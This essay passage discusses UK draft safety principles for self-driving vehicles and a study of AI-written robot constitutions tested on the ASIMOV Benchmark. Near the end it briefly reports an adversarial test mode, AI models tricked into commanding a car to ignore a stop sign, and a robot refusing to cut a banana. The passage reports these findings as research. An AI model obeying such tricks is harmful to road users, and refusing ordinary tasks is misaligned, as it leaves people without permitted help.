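| Obeying traffic rules | 1. Follow traffic law and the Highway Code |
| Vehicle control | 2. Keep control of the vehicle at all times |
| Hazard anticipation, perception and reaction | 3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards |
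| Adaptability to road conditions | 4. Adapt to the road and the weather |
| Interaction with other road users | 5. Behave predictably; 7. Interact safely with everyone, particularly those most at risk; 8. Interact safely with the emergency services |
| Fairness between groups of road users, a principle that the department had itself proposed | 6. Improve road safety for all |
| Features particular to machines | 9. Drive autonomously only within the limits of the design; 10. Take account of the territory |

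The principles about design limits and territory have no close human counterpart. Someone with a full licence may drive through a snowstorm or in an unfamiliar city. A self-driving car may do so only if its makers designed it for such conditions, and it must be able to detect when it is about to exceed its limits and respond. Respondents had also suggested that a fleet should share what its vehicles learn. The department will deal with that, and with software updates, in the conditions it attaches to each authorisation. In Britain, those conditions, rather than the principles, would therefore govern a monthly update like the soup carrier's.

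The draft makes a regulated company responsible for compliance, in line with the tool view of norms, even though each principle is worded as a duty of the vehicle ("self-driving vehicles should").

The principle about territory is the main one that draws on human conduct. If a developer compares a vehicle with human drivers, or uses data from them, the data should come from comparable places and British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Someone must therefore decide which drivers are good enough before measuring what they do, just as an engineer must decide which waiters count as competent.

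Some of the vagueness remains. A vehicle must take "timely" action to avoid a hazard, but the draft does not give a time. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne describe their law firm's objection to the word "considerate", which is how vehicles should behave around pedestrians, cyclists and others at particular risk. They think the word sounds weaker than the standard it is supposed to express.

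Regulators are trying to make the standard testable. Britain's driving-test and vehicle-certification agencies have adapted the framework that examiners use for learner drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more exact definition for lane-keeping systems, under which a careful and competent driver is one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The advantage of such tests is that examiners already know how to apply them to people. But the tests were designed around human mistakes, and a machine may make different ones. For example, it might mistake a picture of a stop sign on a billboard for a real sign, an error that examiners have no reason to check for in learners.

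### Why a human benchmark may be too low

At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 13.4 metres every second. Suppose that a careful driver takes 1.5 seconds to start braking after a child steps into the road, and that a machine takes 0.2 seconds. (These reaction times are assumptions for the sake of the example.) The distance covered before braking is the speed multiplied by the reaction time:

- *Human driver*: 13.4 × 1.5 = 20.1 metres
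- *Machine*: 13.4 × 0.2 = 2.7 metres

If both then slow down by 7 metres per second every second, each needs another 12.8 metres to stop. The person stops after about 33 metres and the machine after about 15.5. If the child is 25 metres away, the machine stops in time, but the person hits the child at about 24 miles per hour.

Few people would blame the driver for having human reflexes. A machine that took 1.5 seconds to react would also hit the child, so it would be just as safe here as a careful person. But if its maker could have built it to react in 0.2 seconds, judging it by the human standard would excuse an injury that was easy to prevent. Slow reflexes can excuse a person, as can a frightened worker's wish to stay alive, but they don't excuse a machine that doesn't share them.

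Human habits still matter even when a machine reacts faster. Suppose a careful driver slows to 20 miles per hour beside a row of parked cars. The driver needs about 19 metres to stop, and a machine with faster reactions could stop in less space even at 30. But if a child runs out five metres ahead, neither can stop in time. The driver hits the child at 20 miles per hour and the machine at about 27. A regulator who compared only stopping distances would approve a car that was more dangerous to this child than a careful person. The department's focus on behaviour, such as driving at a suitable speed, helps to avoid this mistake.

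CIHT (2026), a British professional body for highways and transportation, argues that self-driving vehicles should do more than match careful and competent drivers. It wants a measurable reduction in deaths and serious injuries, and systems that explicitly put the safety of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists first. Some respondents to the 2025 call for evidence compared cars with trains and aircraft, which people expect to be much safer than human drivers. The department cites a survey by the consultancy DG Cities, which found that a standard higher than that of a careful driver could significantly increase public support.

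The act's wording, "equivalent to, or higher than", would allow ministers to choose a higher standard. The Department for Transport gives several reasons against doing so. Nobody has defined one or shown how to measure it. A higher standard would also add to the international requirements, which could delay vehicles that might save lives. One respondent warned that human drivers might become aggressive around cars that were too cautious.

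The argument about definition is not very convincing, because a stricter standard need not be a general one. Officials could keep the careful driver as a minimum and add a maximum reaction time, which engineers can measure on a test track. The argument about delay is better. If self-driving cars would prevent many injuries, each year without them would leave people with injuries they could have avoided. But a limit that existing systems already met would cause no delay, so the argument applies only to requirements that manufacturers would struggle to meet.

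A target for crashes would be harder to use. The department points out that early British trials will be too small to produce statistically useful results, that crash rates differ between types of road, and that some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Testing a fleet against the target would also take many miles. If careful drivers have one serious crash every 20 million miles, a fleet that was exactly as safe would have a 95 per cent chance of driving its first million miles without one, so a clean record over that distance would be almost no evidence of safety. A fleet no safer than careful drivers would have to drive about 60 million miles before its chance of having no serious crash fell below 5 per cent.

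### The crash figures from Waymo

For evidence from real roads, the department turns to Waymo's driverless taxis in the United States. By January 2025 they had covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Compared with human drivers, the company reported:

- 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries;
- 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians;
- 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists; and
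- 82 per cent fewer that injured motorcyclists.

Waymo conducted this research itself, though the Department for Transport describes it as peer-reviewed. The links for these figures in the edition of *Automated Vehicles* presented to Parliament (Department for Transport, 2026) lead to Waymo's website. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury, but it also used data Waymo provided.

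The department concludes only that current vehicles seem to perform better than an average human driver, and warns that other companies' vehicles, or future ones in Britain, may do less well. This caution is necessary because the legal standard is a careful driver, not an average one. Suppose that average drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over a certain distance and Waymo's cars had 15. The cars would be far safer than the standard requires if careful drivers would have had 40 crashes, but would fall short of it if careful drivers would have had 10. The consultation paper does not give a crash rate for careful drivers, so we cannot tell from its figures whether the cars meet the standard.

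Waymo's results could also support a stricter standard. If they are roughly right and would carry over to Britain, a standard based on careful human drivers might allow rival systems that crash much more often than the best one available.

### After the September deadline

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*. The principles were still a draft in October. techUK, a technology trade association that supports the careful-driver standard, wrote in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that the department would now analyse the responses. Parliament must then approve the final statement before it takes effect.

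Officials already apply the standard on a smaller scale. Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road* explains that companies applying to join the government's pilot scheme must show that their vehicles are at least as safe as a competent and careful driver. The self-driving taxis that began taking bookings in London on 3 September 2026 still had safety drivers, according to Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026).

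On 24 June 2026, a week after the British draft appeared, a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the international regulations that the department hoped to match, the first global ones for fully automated driving. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* describes two votes on identical rules. In one, more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part and approved the rules unanimously. Under that agreement, a vehicle produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. In the other, 13 countries, including the United States, Canada and China, added the rules to a 1998 agreement, which does not oblige countries to recognise one another's approvals.

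Reports differ about when the rules will start to apply. An official of the UN working party told the news agency AFP he expected January 2027, while WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives roughly one month from adoption. January is more likely, since early 2027 was also the expected date in the British consultation paper.

According to the British paper, the draft regulation requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. Manufacturers must also have their safety management audited, show that their tests are credible, monitor vehicles in use and record safety data. The international motoring federation's statement, the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, welcomes the rules as a beginning but warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology. That seems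 fair. Most large car markets now share the careful human driver as a minimum standard, but regulators still have to decide how much better a machine should be.

A maker could apply the British method to the soup carrier by asking waiters, hosts and parents what careful serving involves. They would probably mention keeping the pan level, watching for children and warning people. The maker would have to add principles for the machine, such as not carrying hot liquids through a room it has not mapped. But people describing good waiters might not think to mention mistakes that no waiter would make.

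### From a picture to a rule

People don't need to be told not to put a soft toy on a hot stove, but a robot may. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, use the term *semantic safety* for such common-sense limits. There are too many to list by hand, so the researchers have AI models describe possible accidents and write rules to prevent them. The rules form a robot constitution, which engineers add to the start of each request to the model that controls or checks the robot.

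One of their examples starts with an ordinary tabletop and ends with a rule about chainsaws:

1. *Picture.* The researchers take a still image from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks in homes and offices.
2. *Imagined harm.* Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model suggests a change that would make the scene dangerous, in this case adding a chainsaw. An image generator then draws it.
3. *Contexts and instructions.* Gemini invents situations and instructions to go with the new picture. A demolition robot might reasonably use the chainsaw to cut off a table leg, but a robot butler clearing the table should not. An instruction to swing the chainsaw around is undesirable.
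4. *Rule.* At the same time, Gemini writes a rule against the harm: "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being."
5. *Merging.* A model goes through a long list of such rules. It adds a rule to the constitution only if the constitution does not already cover the point and the rule creates no ethical conflict.
6. *Amendment.* A model looks for a situation in which following the rule would be wrong, and then adds a qualification. It can repeat this several times.
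7. *Test.* A model receives the constitution with a new picture, context and instruction, and judges whether the instruction violates the constitution. The researchers compare its answer with human votes.

For the chainsaw rule, the amending model might generate a case in which a rescue worker has to cut towards someone trapped under a tree. Sermanet and colleagues illustrate the step with Asimov's First Law. A robot surgeon that took the law's ban on injuring humans literally might refuse a life-saving operation. The amendment requires the robot to minimise harm, so that it can perform the surgery.

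The researchers also used injury reports from about 100 American hospitals. Gemini turned the reports into short scenarios with safer and more dangerous choices. In one, a man slicing carrots with a slicer can use the guard or forget it. These scenarios served as test questions, while the rules in the robot constitutions came only from the pictures.

Even so, some of the rules would fit the soup case. One 306-line constitution requires the robot to move slowly and predictably when working near people, and not to swing its arm at high speed near anyone. Another requires it to put the safety of others above completing its goals. A robot that followed these rules should not hurry past a child, even if none of them mentions a hot pan.

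### How well the constitutions worked

The questions are part of the ASIMOV Benchmark, which also includes ethical dilemmas, some based on science fiction. Sermanet and colleagues used the benchmark to compare 339 constitutions, testing each with Gemini 1.5 Pro in two modes. In *normal* mode, the model judged the instructions without any attempt to mislead it. In *adversary* mode, the researchers told it to treat good as bad and bad as good, but to follow its constitution strictly. A high score in adversary mode suggests that the constitution is detailed enough to guide a model whose other values are unreliable.

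The table shows how often the model agreed with the human votes. Guessing would give about 50 per cent.

| Constitution | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's three laws after ten rounds of amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules after five rounds | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
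| 128 generated rules after ten rounds | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best average, 84.3 per cent, overstates how much constitutions helped in normal mode, where the same constitution raised agreement only from 83.6 to 87.7 per cent. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the model without a constitution, because the researchers asked it whether an instruction was undesirable, which is a more ambiguous question than whether an instruction breaks a written rule.

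Amendment raised the average score of the list of 32 rules from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. Before amendment, the list did worse in normal mode than having no constitution. But ten rounds of amendment made Asimov's laws worse, so adding exceptions does not reliably improve a rule. The comparison included 339 constitutions, so the winner may also have benefited from luck on these particular questions.

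Length is a practical problem. The winning constitution has nearly 300,000 characters, about as many as a short novel, and the model must process all of them each time it checks an instruction. Sermanet and colleagues argue that people can read a constitution, correct it and agree on it before a robot uses it. This is an advantage over values hidden inside a model, but few owners would read one that long. A constitution based on science fiction had about 17,000 characters and still averaged 81.7 per cent, which seems a better compromise.

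In a separate test, the researchers used seven driving situations in which others had tricked an AI model into giving a car a dangerous command, such as ignoring a stop sign. They asked a second model to check each command against a constitution. It judged all seven correctly with some constitutions, but also with no constitution when the researchers asked it to reason step by step and warned it about tricks. The second check may therefore have mattered more than the rules, though seven situations are too few to tell.

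### Human votes and imagined harms

The collection contains nearly three million instructions but only 1,140 human labels, all in the evaluation set of 2,273 instructions. Of these labels, 789 concern the generated pictures and 163 concern the injury scenarios. On the injury scenarios, agreement rose from 89.7 per cent without a constitution to 94.7 per cent with the best one in that comparison, a difference of about eight answers.

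The videos supplied only ordinary scenes, an AI model generated the possible harms, and people voted on whether instructions were undesirable. Because the voters stated their preferences directly, nobody had to infer what people want from how they behave, which is the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann described. The model had also learned human norms about harm from the text and images it was trained on. However, it will not write a rule against a harm it fails to identify. For example, a model that had never connected the word "hurry" with spilled soup might leave out the rule that the child needed.

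Votes also show what the voters prefer, which may not be right or acceptable to other people. In a live demonstration, the system objected to cutting a banana because one of its rules protected fragile objects, and to cutting an egg because it treated the egg as a living thing. The first objection is an obvious mistake, but Sermanet and colleagues do not count the second as one, since people disagree about using animals for food. They did not collect votes from many regions or cultures, and they recommend that each organisation consult the people its robots will affect and edit the rules to fit. One generated rule forbade touching door handles without adult supervision, which would be absurd in most homes but might suit some hospitals.

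The benchmark also tests judgements about instructions, not movements. A model could correctly reject the instruction "hurry" when a child is nearby, and the robot could still carry the pan too fast. A rule to move slowly near people does not specify a speed, so engineers would have to choose one and test it with a moving robot, as regulators do with cars.

A constitution also does not determine a robot's behaviour by itself. On the injury scenarios, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the voters 87.6 per cent of the time when it used Asimov's three laws, while OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed 92.0 per cent of the time with the same laws. Google has since replaced Gemini 1.5 Pro, and newer models may score differently. If a monthly update gave the soup carrier a new model but left its constitution unchanged, the robot might interpret "slowly" differently, so its maker would need to repeat the tests.
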